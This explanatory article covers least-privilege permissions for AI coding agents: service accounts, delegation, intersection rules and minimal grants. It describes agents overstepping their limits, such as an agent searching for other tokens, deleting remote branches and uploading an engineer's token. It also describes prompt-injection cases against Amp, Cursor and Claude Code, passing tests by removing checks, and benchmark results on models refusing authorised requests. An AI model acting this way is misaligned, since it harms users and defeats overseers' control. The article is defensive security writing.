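# Least-privilege permissions for AI agents with access to tools, repositories and credentials

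## What an agent's permissions consist of and what least privilege asks

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act by calling tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a connection to a code-hosting service. Its permissions are everything that those tools, and the accounts and keys behind them, let it do. Least privilege is the computer security principle, about fifty years old, that a program or person should have no more authority than the job needs. Engineers first applied it to programs whose steps a programmer had written in advance. An agent works out its steps as it goes, partly from text it comes across, so whoever sets its permissions has to decide what it may do without knowing what it will try.

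### The example: a test-fixing agent and three repositories

A hypothetical company runs an online shop and stores its code, along with the code's history, in three repositories. The front-end repository holds the pages customers see, the payments repository holds the code that charges their cards, and the infrastructure repository holds the configuration of the company's servers, networks and cloud accounts.

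The company wants an agent only to fix failing automated tests in its front-end repository. When a test fails, the agent reads the code and the test output, edits files, reruns the tests, pushes the change to a separate branch and opens a pull request, which is a proposal that a developer reviews before it becomes part of the main code. The agent must never deploy (put a version of the software live), read payment code or change infrastructure. The ban on payment code differs from the other two because reading the code is itself the harm. A grant (the set of permissions the company gives the agent) that made everything outside the front-end repository read-only would therefore still break that ban.

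### The path of one tool call

Suppose the agent has repaired a test and now has to push its branch. The model cannot do this itself. "The model never runs anything on its own," explains Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models. It produces a tool call, a request to run a named function or command with given arguments, and the harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries the request out. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the details of a push filled in, it runs as follows:

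1. The harness sends the model a prompt containing its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tool definitions. One definition describes a shell tool, which takes a command, a working directory and a time limit.
2. The model replies with a call to the shell tool, giving the git push command and the name of the branch as arguments.
3. The harness starts a process on the computer to run the command.
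4. The git program finds a credential (a key, token or password that proves an identity or carries permissions) and sends it to the code-hosting service along with the changes.
5. The service checks whether the holder of that credential may write to that branch, and accepts or refuses.
6. The harness adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message instead of another tool call.

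An agent's permissions depend on four things: the tools it is given, the process that runs them, the credentials that process can access, and the rules of the service the tools call.

The list of tools determines what the model can request. A tool that opens pull requests in one repository is narrow, but a shell tool accepts any command, so it can do what most other tools do. OpenAI's *Local shell* documentation tells developers to sandbox or filter commands before running them. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), most agents receive a tool's full permission set, such as read and write access to a whole filesystem when they need only a few project files. Agents now get many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes it as an open standard in which developers expose data through MCP servers and AI applications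 connect to those servers as clients. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports that the protocol's main developer kits were downloaded nearly half a billion times a month by July 2026.

The process matters because the operating system does not distinguish agents from other processes. *Your coding agent has your keys* points out that a coding agent on a laptop runs as an ordinary process under the user's account. So do the package managers and test runners it starts, and Unix file permissions give them all the same access as the user. A sandbox, which is a set of operating-system limits on what a process and its children can read, write or reach, can narrow this access, but only for the processes inside it. The Codex sandbox applies to Codex's own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Two tools in the model's list may therefore run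 under quite different restrictions.

Each credential has a scope, the named part of its authority, such as write access to one repository. The push works with either a token for the front-end repository alone or one with write access to all three of the company's repositories, so a successful push doesn't show which token the agent holds.

The service that receives an agent's request makes the final decision on whether to allow it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that party may do what it requests. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a given request. However, the service receives only the token and the request. If the token permits a push to the infrastructure repository, the service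 cannot detect that the user asked only for a test to be fixed.

An operation succeeds on a given path only if all four places allow it, but the agent may have other paths to the same result. If the company removes a deployment tool from the list but leaves the shell, a deployment script and a cloud credential, the agent can still deploy. The agent's authority footprint is the set of all operations that the grant lets it perform through any path, whether or not it needs them. A reviewer who reads only the list of tools sees only part of that footprint.

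### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), the classic guidance on this, sets out eight design principles for systems shared by many people. Three of them matter most for agents.

Least privilege requires every program and every user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit the damage an accident or error can do. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. In the example, the agent gets write access to branches of the front-end repository and no access to the payments repository. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) uses nearly the same case to argue that permissions should follow from the developer's task, so that fixing a failing test does not also grant write access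 to the build pipeline.

Fail-safe defaults mean that access decisions rest "on permission rather than exclusion". The designer lists what the agent may do, and the system refuses everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this approach because people notice its mistakes sooner. If the company forgets to let the agent read the test log, the agent fails on its first run and somebody soon fixes the omission. If the company lists exclusions instead and forgets the payments repository, nothing fails, and the gap may stay open for years. Exclusions also leave any new repository open by default, whereas a permission list keeps it out of reach until someone grants access.

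Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder extend this to start-up, recovery and maintenance, require a dependable way to identify the source of each request, and advise suspicion of any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check. Carefully checking an agent's use of the pull-request tool achieves little if the agent can send the same request to the code host through the shell. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the system should decide whether to authorise each tool call when it is made, and should not treat a broad credential issued at the start as consent to everything that follows.

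Because permissions can change, Saltzer and Schroeder note that determining whether a user named O'Hara can read file X requires checking whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can alter the list of people who have access, and whether O'Hara can alter who may alter that list. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an example involving the coding agent Amp, which could edit its own settings file. In an attack, hostile text led Amp to add commands to the list of those it could run without approval. The agent's grant excluded those commands, but its footprint included them from the start, because it could write to the file where the grant was kept.

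Saltzer and Schroeder offer the eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a designer who finds a violation should look harder there. Least privilege is the hardest of them to satisfy for agents, because an agent's job keeps changing. An Android app does a fixed set of things, and its developer can declare the permissions it needs once, at installation. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service. The right grant is access to that issue, write access to its comment box and nothing else in the user's session. If the user asks for a summary of the same issue a minute later, the right grant changes. The test-fixing agent is an easier case, because the company can describe its one task in advance.

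### Inherited authority

Most coding agents instead start with their user's permissions. HelixML's *Your agent shouldn't be you* (2026), an engineering post by a company that sells an agent platform, lists what an agent gets when a developer installs it on a laptop: the developer's git credentials, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud session and token for the npm package registry. The agent gets this access without anyone deciding to grant it, because it runs as the developer who started it.

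The excess is large because a company fits a person's access to their role, while an agent needs access for only one task. A developer at the shop might work on the front end most days, help with payments occasionally, and be on call for the servers one week a month. That developer has good reason to have write access to all three repositories and a live cloud session. An agent that inherits the session to fix one front-end test can do all three things the company has forbidden, even though no one set the permissions incorrectly. The excess also outlasts the task. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) treats the gap between what an agent is supposed to do and what it can do as a standing exposure that persists after a session ends and may take a different form in the next.

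Inheritance also creates what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. A confused deputy is a program that acts with authority from more than one party and cannot distinguish between them. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents, which take instructions both from the person who installed them and from whichever document or tool description they retrieved last. When every command uses the same inherited credentials, a command from a stranger's document runs with the developer's full authority. A service account, which is used by a program rather than a person, removes the inheritance, but someone still has to choose what that account may do.

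### Mistakes, overreach and prompt injection

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts the dangerous actions of its coding agent by cause. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. An overeager agent understands the goal but, to reach it, does more than the user would have approved. In one case, an agent met an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens without asking. The company's incident log also records deleted remote branches, an engineer's GitHub token uploaded to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributed all three to overeagerness.

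It is hard to say how often this happens in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) examined sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety pipeline had flagged. When users approved actions by hand, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was serious enough to damage a production system, compared with 2.4% when an automated reviewer made the decisions. These figures rely on another model's grading and cover only flagged sessions, so neither is a rate for all use.

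In a prompt injection, an adversary puts text in material the agent reads, such as a web page, a code comment or a bug report, and the agent takes it as an instruction. This works because a model receives the user's request and the retrieved material as one stream of text and does not reliably tell them apart. Filtering out every instruction in retrieved text would not solve the problem, because agents need some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation, for example, is supposed to change what the agent does. In one of their cases, a malicious ticket in the project tracker Jira caused Cursor, an AI code editor, to leak repository secrets and cloud credentials from the user's machine, after the developer had switched off approval for such steps. An agent that repairs front-end tests does not need cloud credentials, and the same ticket would have exposed less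 if they had not been on the machine.

Models have become better at resisting injection attacks. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models under the automated reviewer. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with automated review and 19.03% with full access. However, the attacks were tuned against an older Claude model, so the zero success rate may not hold against an attacker who has time to tune attacks against the model in use. Willison, a programmer who often writes on the subject, still worries more about injection than accidental damage.

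A narrow grant works against all of these causes because it does not depend on telling them apart. If the agent's credential cannot reach the infrastructure repository, the agent is refused access whether it is confused, overeager or hijacked. The refusal would also hold for another cause Anthropic names, a model that pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic had not seen in practice when it wrote. Unlike a fixed limit, detection can miss an attack. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an attacker can look for the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate monitor gets wrong.

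No grant can prevent an agent from misusing the authority its task needs. The test-fixing agent has to edit front-end code, so it can make a failing test pass by removing the test's checks. If hostile text has hijacked it, it can add a line to the checkout page that copies card numbers as customers type them, without touching the payments repository. Finer permissions reduce this risk somewhat. In another case from Christodorescu and colleagues, Claude Code leaked secrets through ping, a harmless-looking network command that it could run without approval. A rule restricting which addresses ping may contact would have blocked that route. But permissions can control only which files the agent edits, so the developer who reviews the pull request has to judge whether the edits are good.

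## Deciding which identity the agent acts under

Every credential belongs to an account, so before the company can limit what the test-fixing agent may do, it has to decide which account the agent will use. The agent can use a developer's login, as most coding agents do. It can have its own service account. Or it can use delegated access, in which it acts with some or all of a particular user's rights.

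### Service-account practice, applied to agents

Companies gave programs their own accounts long before they had agents. The usual example is a deployment pipeline, which releases new software automatically. According to *Google Cloud Best practices for using service accounts in deployment pipelines* (2022), a pipeline with its own account keeps working after the person who wrote it leaves, and fewer people need write access to the systems it manages. With its own account, the test-fixing agent also keeps working when an employee leaves. The shop's developers still need their write access, though, because they will go on editing front-end code themselves.

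Google Cloud advises customers to create a separate service account for each purpose. Its guide *Choose the best way to use and authenticate service accounts* explains that when several applications share an account, some will fail if it holds only the permissions they all need, and each will have too much access if it holds every permission any of them needs. Suppose a company runs one agent that fixes tests and another that updates libraries in the payments repository. If they share an account, the test-fixing agent can read payment code.

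One account per workload therefore suits agents well, provided that "workload" means the job, not the software. The same coding agent might fix front-end tests in one place and edit server configuration in another, and those jobs need separate accounts. In its security guidance for agents, Microsoft advises against going further and creating a new identity for every task. It recommends a stable identity with few standing permissions, plus temporary permissions for work that needs more.

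The agent should not share its account with people. If a developer and the agent share a login, the log records a push but not which of them made it. The first requirement in *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a proposed authorisation framework for agents, is that an agent has its own identity and does not impersonate a user.

If an account stays active after its creator leaves, people may forget why it exists. Microsoft asks for a named owner, who approves the account's access and responds to incidents, and for a written statement of its purpose. The statement matters more for an agent than for a pipeline, because a pipeline's owner can read the script to see what it will do. A reviewer can compare the agent's permissions with a statement such as "Fixes failing tests in the front-end repository and opens pull requests; never deploys, reads payment code or changes infrastructure."

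Removing old accounts is the practice companies most easily neglect. An employee has a leaving date, but as Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) points out, a software account can fall out of use without anyone closing it. Of the 174 million software accounts that Microsoft found in its customers' clouds in 2023, 40% had used none of their permissions for 90 days, down from 80% a year earlier. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 29% of Google Cloud service accounts with active access keys had keys more than three years old, up from about 17% in 2023. An old key suggests that nobody has examined the account for some time, though it does not prove that the work has ended.

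An inventory of agent accounts, with the owner and purpose of each, makes regular review possible. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends reviewing agents' tool permissions every quarter. Scheduled reviews are not enough on their own, because an agent's job can grow between them. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role, then asks it to fix the problems it finds, grants it more write access than intended, and never revisits the decision. To prevent this, Microsoft recommends requiring fresh approval whenever the workflow changes materially. For the test-fixing agent, a new tool or repository would be such a change.

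### NIST control AC-6 and the evidence on unused permissions

The US standards institute NIST makes least privilege a formal requirement, AC-6, in its catalogue SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. AC-6 allows users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", only the access that their assigned tasks need. An agent is such a process, so an organisation that follows the catalogue needs no new rule to cover agents. NIST also tells organisations to consider creating additional accounts where least privilege calls for them, which supports giving the agent its own account. A supplement, AC-6(7), *Review of User Privileges*, requires organisations to review privileges at intervals they set and remove any that are no longer necessary.

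AC-6 states a result and leaves open how to reach it, and cloud data suggest that few organisations do. Writers on the subject often cite a finding that companies use under 5% of the cloud permissions they grant, as Rijo (2026) does in *Least-privilege access*. The figure comes from Microsoft, which has published several versions:

- Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions.
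- Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), based on more than 500 risk assessments, put the share of granted permissions in use at 1% for all identities and under 5% for software accounts.
- The multicloud report that Microsoft published in 2024 covered 209 million identities and put the share at 2% overall and 3% for software accounts.

These percentages should be read with caution, because Microsoft took them from customers of a product it sold for trimming permissions. More than half of the identities in the 2024 report could use every permission on every resource. Even a busy account that holds all of the roughly 51,000 permissions in the report will use a tiny share of them, so these accounts lower the average, as do inactive ones. An unused permission may still be necessary, since a company may need the right to restore a backup only once in several years.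 The figures don't measure AI agents, but they do show that, under ordinary administration, software accounts accumulate far more authority than they use.

### Where agents strain the practice

Microsoft's 2023 report advises companies to track the "predictable behavior patterns" of software accounts and fit permissions to them. A pipeline has such patterns because it runs the same script each time, but the test-fixing agent's needs can change with each task. It might correct a date format on Monday, then on Tuesday find that a test fails because a library is out of date and need to fetch a new version from the package registry. Permissions based on Monday's run would block Tuesday's fix, while permissions that covered every possible failure would be broader than either task required. The company can still use the account's permissions as an outer limit and grant the agent a narrower set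 for each task.

Prompt injection also makes an agent's account harder to protect than a pipeline's. A company can protect a pipeline's account by protecting the script that controls it. An agent, however, may follow instructions that an outsider has placed in the text it reads, and its credential proves only which account sent a request, not whose instruction led to it. The owner should therefore choose the account's permissions on the assumption that the agent will follow an outsider's instruction on some run.

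A single account is also a problem when one agent serves many users, because it gives the agent the same authority for each of them. A pipeline does the same thing whoever starts it, but developers, designers and contractors can all ask an agent in the company's staff chat for different things.

### An account of its own or delegated access

Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mix of the two. They tend to notice the omission during an incident, when the logs contain the tool call but not who authorised it or under what role.

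When an agent has its own account, its actions are easy to tell from a person's, but the log does not include who requested them. Delegated access ties each action to a user. If the agent uses that user's login, however, reviewers cannot tell from the log which actions the user took and which the agent took in the user's name. For good attribution, the log needs to identify both the agent and the user. Microsoft recommends recording the agent's identity, the user it acts for, the role and scope in force, the resource, the action, and an identifier that links the agent's tool call to the resulting change in another system.

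An agent that acts under its own account has the same access no matter who makes the request. This is an advantage if that access is narrow, as with an account limited to the front-end repository, but a danger if some requesters have fewer rights than the agent. With delegated access, the agent is limited to the user's rights, so a contractor cannot use it to see what only employees may see. But the agent's access also grows with the user's, so a developer with write access to all three repositories could give the agent all of it.

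A company can stop an agent that has its own account by disabling that account. Employees keep their own access, but nobody can use the agent. Delegation lets the company stop the agent from acting for one user without affecting the others, provided the agent's access is separate from the user's login. If the agent uses a developer's password or key, the company has to cancel the developer's access too. Microsoft advises companies to practise disabling an agent before they need to, and to check that the procedure invalidates its credentials and tokens.

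A separate account suits the test-fixing agent. The agent's work is limited to one repository, the developers who use the agent all have access to that repository, and the agent has to keep working when any of them leaves. An assistant that searches employees' mail and documents is better suited to delegated access, because what it may read depends on who is asking. Many agents need a combination, in which the agent has its own account and each request also identifies the user it is made for.

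### The confused deputy and the intersection rule

Suppose a designer at the shop may read front-end code but not change it. The designer asks the agent to fix a test, and the agent pushes a branch with its own credential. The code-hosting service accepts the push because the agent's account has write access. The agent has become a confused deputy, using its own permissions to make a change that the designer isn't allowed to make. Nobody has attacked the system, and the designer may not know that the request exceeds their permissions.

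The usual remedy is to let an action through only if the user, the agent and the task all allow it. In terms of sets, the agent's effective authority is the intersection of the user's rights, the agent's rights and the task's grant. For the shop, with "push" meaning a push to a separate branch:

- Developer = {read front end, push front end, edit issues, read payments, deploy}
- Designer = {read front end, edit issues}
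- Agent = {read front end, push front end, edit issues}
- Task = {read front end, push front end}

Developer ∩ Agent ∩ Task = {read front end, push front end}

Designer ∩ Agent ∩ Task = {read front end}

When the agent works for the developer, it can fix the test. It cannot read payment code or deploy, because its account lacks those rights, and it cannot edit issues, because the task does not require it. When it works for the designer, it can read the code and explain the failure but cannot push a repair, because the designer cannot push code. Leaving out any one of these sets would allow actions that should be blocked. If the user's rights were not checked, the designer could push code through the agent, and if they were the only check, the agent could deploy for the developer.

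Ibrahim and Li build a similar intersection into their framework. An agent may open a resource only if a user with access to it has delegated authority to the agent, the delegation covers the resource, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation the resource belongs to. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, which lets the agent read an engineering folder that Bob may view. The agent loses access when the hour ends, although Bob's own rights have not changed.

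The rule can be stricter than a company wants. The shop might be happy to let designers request test fixes, since a developer reviews every pull request. It should then record "request a test fix" as a right that designers hold, so that someone has made the decision openly. Runs that no user starts, such as a nightly repair of failed tests, are also a problem, because Ibrahim and Li require a user's delegation behind every agent. If the service account's owner supplies it, the agent stops when the owner leaves, which a service account is meant to prevent. The company can renew the delegation at each change of owner, or let scheduled runs use the intersection of just the agent's rights and the task's grant.

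Some part of the system also has to compute the intersection of the user's and the agent's permissions. A service that receives only the agent's credential cannot apply the user's limits. AWS lists failing to pass the user's identity with the tool call as a common mistake, because every call then runs with the agent's permissions.

### Whether models respect who is authorised

An intersection works when the company has written the rights down in advance. But permission sometimes depends on a fact in a business system, such as whether a customer has consented or whether a supplier's bank details have passed a check. A company might leave the model to look up such facts and act on them.

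Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, tested how well models do this. They wrote 100 office tasks, each in two versions. Both versions have the same tools and policies, and in nearly all the tasks the request is worded the same way, but a record in the company's systems makes the request authorised in only one version. In one task, an agent is asked to pay an invoice to a new recipient. If the recipient has passed verification, the agent should read the bank details and pay. Otherwise, it should refuse without opening the confidential record. A model passes the pair only if it completes the authorised work and causes no harm in either version, so a model that always acts or always refuses will fail. Reading a protected record without authority counts as harm.

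OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the 11 model configurations, passing 59.8% of pairs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was effectively tied with it at 59.3%, and the weakest configuration passed 10.3%. Astra and Neon made different kinds of errors. Neon never made a forbidden payment or other change, but it read protected records in 34.3% of the unauthorised cases. Astra caused harm of any kind in 7.7% of those cases, but it refused or put off 31.8% of legitimate requests. On the 42 tasks that restricted reading, Astra passed 72.2% and Neon 10.3%.

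Across all the models, 78.3% of violations were reads the agent made before checking whether it was allowed to, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had already seen the evidence. Under the shop's ban on reading payment code, an agent that opens the payments repository to find out whether it is allowed there has already broken the rule, even if it then does nothing more.

Zhao and Lin also tested a remedy on 12 read-restricted tasks, which they had finalized before running any model on them. They added a checklist of about sixty words that named the conditions to confirm but not the answers. Success rates for the four models tested rose from between 30.6% and 86.1% to at least 97.2%, so the models could apply the rules once told which ones mattered. The experiment was small, and only the weakest model's gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.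 Writing such a checklist also requires knowing the relevant conditions beforehand. Zhao and Lin used trial runs to decide which of the 100 main tasks to keep, so the pass rates on those tasks are not estimates for ordinary office work.

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how models behave when the harness tells them who is authorised. Its 135 pairs of test cases are set in a fictional consulting firm. In some pairs, a user asks for an action that the session permits in one case but not in the other. In others, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a memo, and the two cases differ either in whether the memo's author is a verified colleague or in whether the session permits the action. The study tested ten models in April and May 2026, and newer models have since replaced several of them. It compared a prompt with no authorisation information, a prompt that labelled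 the source of each document and listed the session's permissions, and the second prompt combined with an ideal outside check that blocks every unauthorised call.

| Condition | Both versions correct | Unauthorised requests refused | Authorised requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about authority | 5.8% | 40% | 61.0% |
| Sources and permissions in the prompt | 49.3% | 86% | 62.9% |
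| The same, with an outside check | 62.9% | 100% | 62.9% |

Without the information, the two versions look identical to the model, so the 5.8% is random variation. Supplying the information more than doubled refusals of unauthorised requests but hardly changed how often the models did authorised work. Siu and colleagues examined 500 failures on authorised requests. In 22% of them, the model had refused because the material seemed sensitive, with remarks such as "this is HR data", although the user had permission. An outside check cannot fix this, because it can only block calls the model makes. Part of the shortfall arises because the test cut models off after five turns. Excluding those cases raises completion to 66.7%.

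A prompt without information about the user's identity and permissions is realistic for some products. Siu and colleagues traced the code of four agent runtimes in the open-source OpenClaw family and found that none gives the model a stable user identifier or a list of the user's permissions. One of them, IronClaw, keeps the identifier internally but drops it before the message reaches the model.

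Results from both benchmarks support enforcing the intersection outside the model. Prompts can still tell the model who made a request and what that person may do, but they cannot be the only barrier. When Siu and colleagues planted false permissions or false source labels in documents, the models followed them in 25 of 300 runs. For the designer's request, the outside check is a simple lookup in a list of rights. The check is harder when a bug report contains a hostile instruction to change front-end code, because such changes fall within the permissions of the user, the agent and the task. To refuse that call, the check would need information about which text prompted it.

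### Passing authority to sub-agents

An agent can hand part of its job to another agent, called a sub-agent. The test-fixing agent might start one to search the code for every use of a function it plans to change. The sub-agent should receive the intersection of the parent's effective authority and what the subtask needs. Here the parent can read and push, but the search needs only reading, so the sub-agent can only read. Any agent that the sub-agent starts can do no more than read. An intersection can remove operations but never add any, so authority shrinks or stays the same at each step. Ibrahim and Li call this attenuation.

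The framework lets a delegator limit authority by resource or action, by conditions such as location, by time, or by requiring several people to approve. It can also limit how many times agents may pass authority on. A limit of zero forbids the agent to delegate at all, and a limit of one allows a single further step. Attenuation is still needed, because an agent allowed to delegate only once could pass its full authority to a sub-agent. Each request is checked for a valid chain of delegation back to a user, so ending the original delegation also cuts off every agent that depended on it.

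Instructions alone do not reduce an agent's permissions. A sub-agent that runs in the parent's process with the parent's token can push code even if the parent told it only to search. The organization has to give the sub-agent a separate credential, or at least run it in a harness that provides only read-only tools.

### Modest grants that combine

A reviewer who approves permissions one at a time can miss what they allow together. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but the agent can combine information from all of them and take actions that nobody approved as a whole.

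The same can happen across several agents. Suppose the shop adds an agent that reviews and approves pull requests, and another that deploys whatever reaches the main code. The test-fixing agent still has no right to deploy, but the reviewing agent reads its pull requests, so a misleading description or a hidden instruction in one of them could lead to an approval and then a deployment.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such chains. The method records a possible link from one agent to another when the first can write something the second reads, or when the two can exchange messages. It then measures how far apart the resources the two agents can reach are in the organisation. For two different resources, the distance is F × 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth in the organisation chart of the smallest unit that contains both, and F is a multiplier between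 1 and 2 for sensitive material. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering meet one level below the top, and with F at 1.75 the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. For two resources within one finance team, it is about 0.01. The company chooses a threshold and examines every link whose distance is at or above it.

One pattern the method flags is an agent that can influence the decision on its own access. In the example, one agent submits evidence to a review queue, and a second agent reads the queue and decides whether to release a resource to the first. Neither agent's permissions look excessive on their own.

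Parisel illustrates the theory with an invented company and offers no data on how often such chains cause harm. The multipliers and the threshold are matters of judgement, and the method deliberately treats every possible influence as real, so it will flag links that no agent ever uses. A company with three repositories can skip the formula and instead list what each agent writes and which other agents read it, then follow the links. If they lead from the test-fixing agent to a deployment, a person should approve the pull request before the deployment happens.

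## Working out the smallest grant that a task needs

The intersection rule uses the task's grant as an input, so someone still has to decide which permissions the grant should include. The standard "no more than the job needs" is too vague to settle a disagreement between two reviewers who propose different sets of permissions. A few definitions from set theory make the standard precise and show that more than one grant can meet it.

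### Footprints and minimal grants

The definitions come from Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*. A task T is the set of operations that the work requires. Each permission s authorises a set of operations M(s), which the service lists in its documentation. The authority footprint A(F) of a grant F is the union of everything its permissions authorise:

A(F) = ⋃ M(s), taken over every s in F

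The grant is sufficient if T ⊆ A(F), meaning that it covers every operation in the task. One grant is smaller than another if its footprint is a proper subset of the other's. A sufficient grant is minimal if no smaller grant is sufficient.

Suppose the shop's code-hosting service offers four permissions:

| Permission | Operations it authorises |
|---|---|
| Contributor | read front-end code, push a branch, open a pull request, edit issues |
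| Pipeline operator | read front-end test logs, deploy the front end |
| Log viewer | read front-end test logs, read payments test logs |
| Maintainer | everything that contributor and pipeline operator authorise, plus merging pull requests |

The test-fixing agent's task is T = {read front-end code, push a branch, open a pull request, read front-end test logs}. Only contributor and maintainer authorise the first three operations. Pipeline operator, log viewer and maintainer each authorise the fourth. A sufficient grant needs at least one permission for every operation, which leaves three candidates worth comparing:

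- A({contributor, pipeline operator}) = T ∪ {edit issues, deploy}
- A({contributor, log viewer}) = T ∪ {edit issues, read payments test logs}
- A({maintainer}) = T ∪ {edit issues, deploy, merge}

The maintainer grant is a single permission, but it is not minimal, because its footprint contains everything in the first grant's footprint and adds merging. The other two grants are both minimal. Neither footprint contains the other, since one includes deployment and the other includes the payments logs. A minimal grant can still be over-privileged. The service offers no narrower way to push code, so both of these grants also let the agent edit issues, which it doesn't need to do.

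The shop should accept neither grant, because it has forbidden the agent to deploy, and error messages in the payments logs may quote lines of payment code. It can change the task instead of the grant. If the harness fetches the front-end log with a credential that the agent cannot use and passes the text to the model, T no longer includes reading logs, and {contributor} becomes the only minimal grant.

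The designer also chooses how finely to divide the operations. Permission to push a branch could cover any branch or only branches whose names start with a certain word. Surapani and colleagues argue that least privilege has to apply at several levels, including which tools the agent can see, which arguments it may pass to them and how much of the output returns to the model. A finer division allows a tighter grant but gives the company more rules to write and maintain.

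### Tasks with several smallest grants

Xu measured how often designers working with real services must choose between several minimal grants. Google publishes a table of 23,852 methods (requests that a program can send to its services) with the scopes that authorise each one, and 46% of the methods that need a scope accept more than one. Microsoft publishes a similar table, with 919 permissions, for Graph, its interface to Microsoft 365 and related services. There is no public record of the tasks that agents perform on these services, so Xu generated tasks from the tables by grouping operations on the same kind of resource, then found every minimal sufficient grant for each task.

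On Graph, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had more than one minimal grant, depending on whether the program acted for a work user, for a personal user or under its own identity. The highest figure comes from only 24 tasks, and the other two from more than 400 each. On Google, the share was 3.2% of 2,822 tasks. Xu attributes the difference to Google's finer scopes for individual services. These percentages describe the permission tables, not the daily work of agents, who may use the troublesome operations more or less often than Xu's tasks do.

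One of the Google tasks is to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, the company's data warehouse. Two scopes are minimal for it:

| Scope | Methods authorised | Services reached | Methods that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 27 | 61 |

The bigquery scope gives an agent access to less data than the other scope but lets it do more damage. A company would choose the bigquery scope if it mainly fears leaks, and the other if it mainly fears lost or altered data. The definition of least privilege doesn't determine which choice is right.

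Other cases look easier. On Graph, a program that lists and creates records of what other applications may do can hold either Directory.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests), or DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 11. Both are minimal, because the smaller permission reaches at least one endpoint that the larger one does not. Most reviewers would choose the smaller one if they knew the numbers. But they might miss the difference if they rely on Microsoft's privilege scale, which rates both permissions at level 4, its highest level. The scale gives both grants the same rating in 67.4% of such pairs for work users and 74.4% for programs with their own identity. It is coarse in general, and also gives equal ratings to about 61% of pairs in which one grant plainly contains the other.

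Counting operations would separate the two Graph permissions but would not settle every case. Xu scored the competing grants by how many operations they allow, how many of those change data, how many services they reach and whether they include administrative functions. Two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of the Google pairs and for 15.7% to 23.4% of pairs in the two larger Graph groups. In those cases, the choice depends on which harm the company most wants to avoid, so Xu recommends showing the alternatives side by side to whoever approves the grant.

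Vendors could remove many of these dilemmas by offering narrower permissions. When two competing grants both cover a task, a permission for only the operations they share would also cover it, and would be smaller than either. In the shop's case, this would be a permission to read only the front-end logs.

Xu found little sign on Google that an agent acquiring permissions one at a time ends up with more than it would need if the whole job were planned in advance. In 23,448 generated workflows, taking the narrowest option at each step led to a minimal grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time. On Google, each individual choice between competing permissions matters more than the order in which the agent asks for them. Xu did not run this test on Graph, where competing grants are far more common.

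### How six models chose between grants

When an agent proposes its own permissions, its model may not choose the narrowest grant that would do the job. Xu gave six frontier models, each from a different vendor, lists of grants that would all do the job. In the first experiment, every option was minimal. When the models saw only the names of the permissions, they picked the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one with the most 20.6%. When the prompt also gave the number of operations each grant authorised, they picked the narrowest 79.9% of the time. An organisation that lets a model propose permissions should give it those numbers, which software can calculate from the vendor's table.

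In the second experiment, the models chose from a mix of minimal and larger grants and were told to take the option that added the least authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, so they would score nearly full marks on a benchmark that checks only for minimality. But they chose the grant with the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time. In 22.1% of decisions, another available grant was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one, so no trade-off between them could justify the model's choice.

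The answers also varied from run to run. When Xu repeated decisions from the first experiment five times with some randomness in the model's output, a model gave the same answer all five times in 73.7% of cases. A company that asks a model to pick a grant should save and reuse the answer, since asking again may produce a different grant for the same task.

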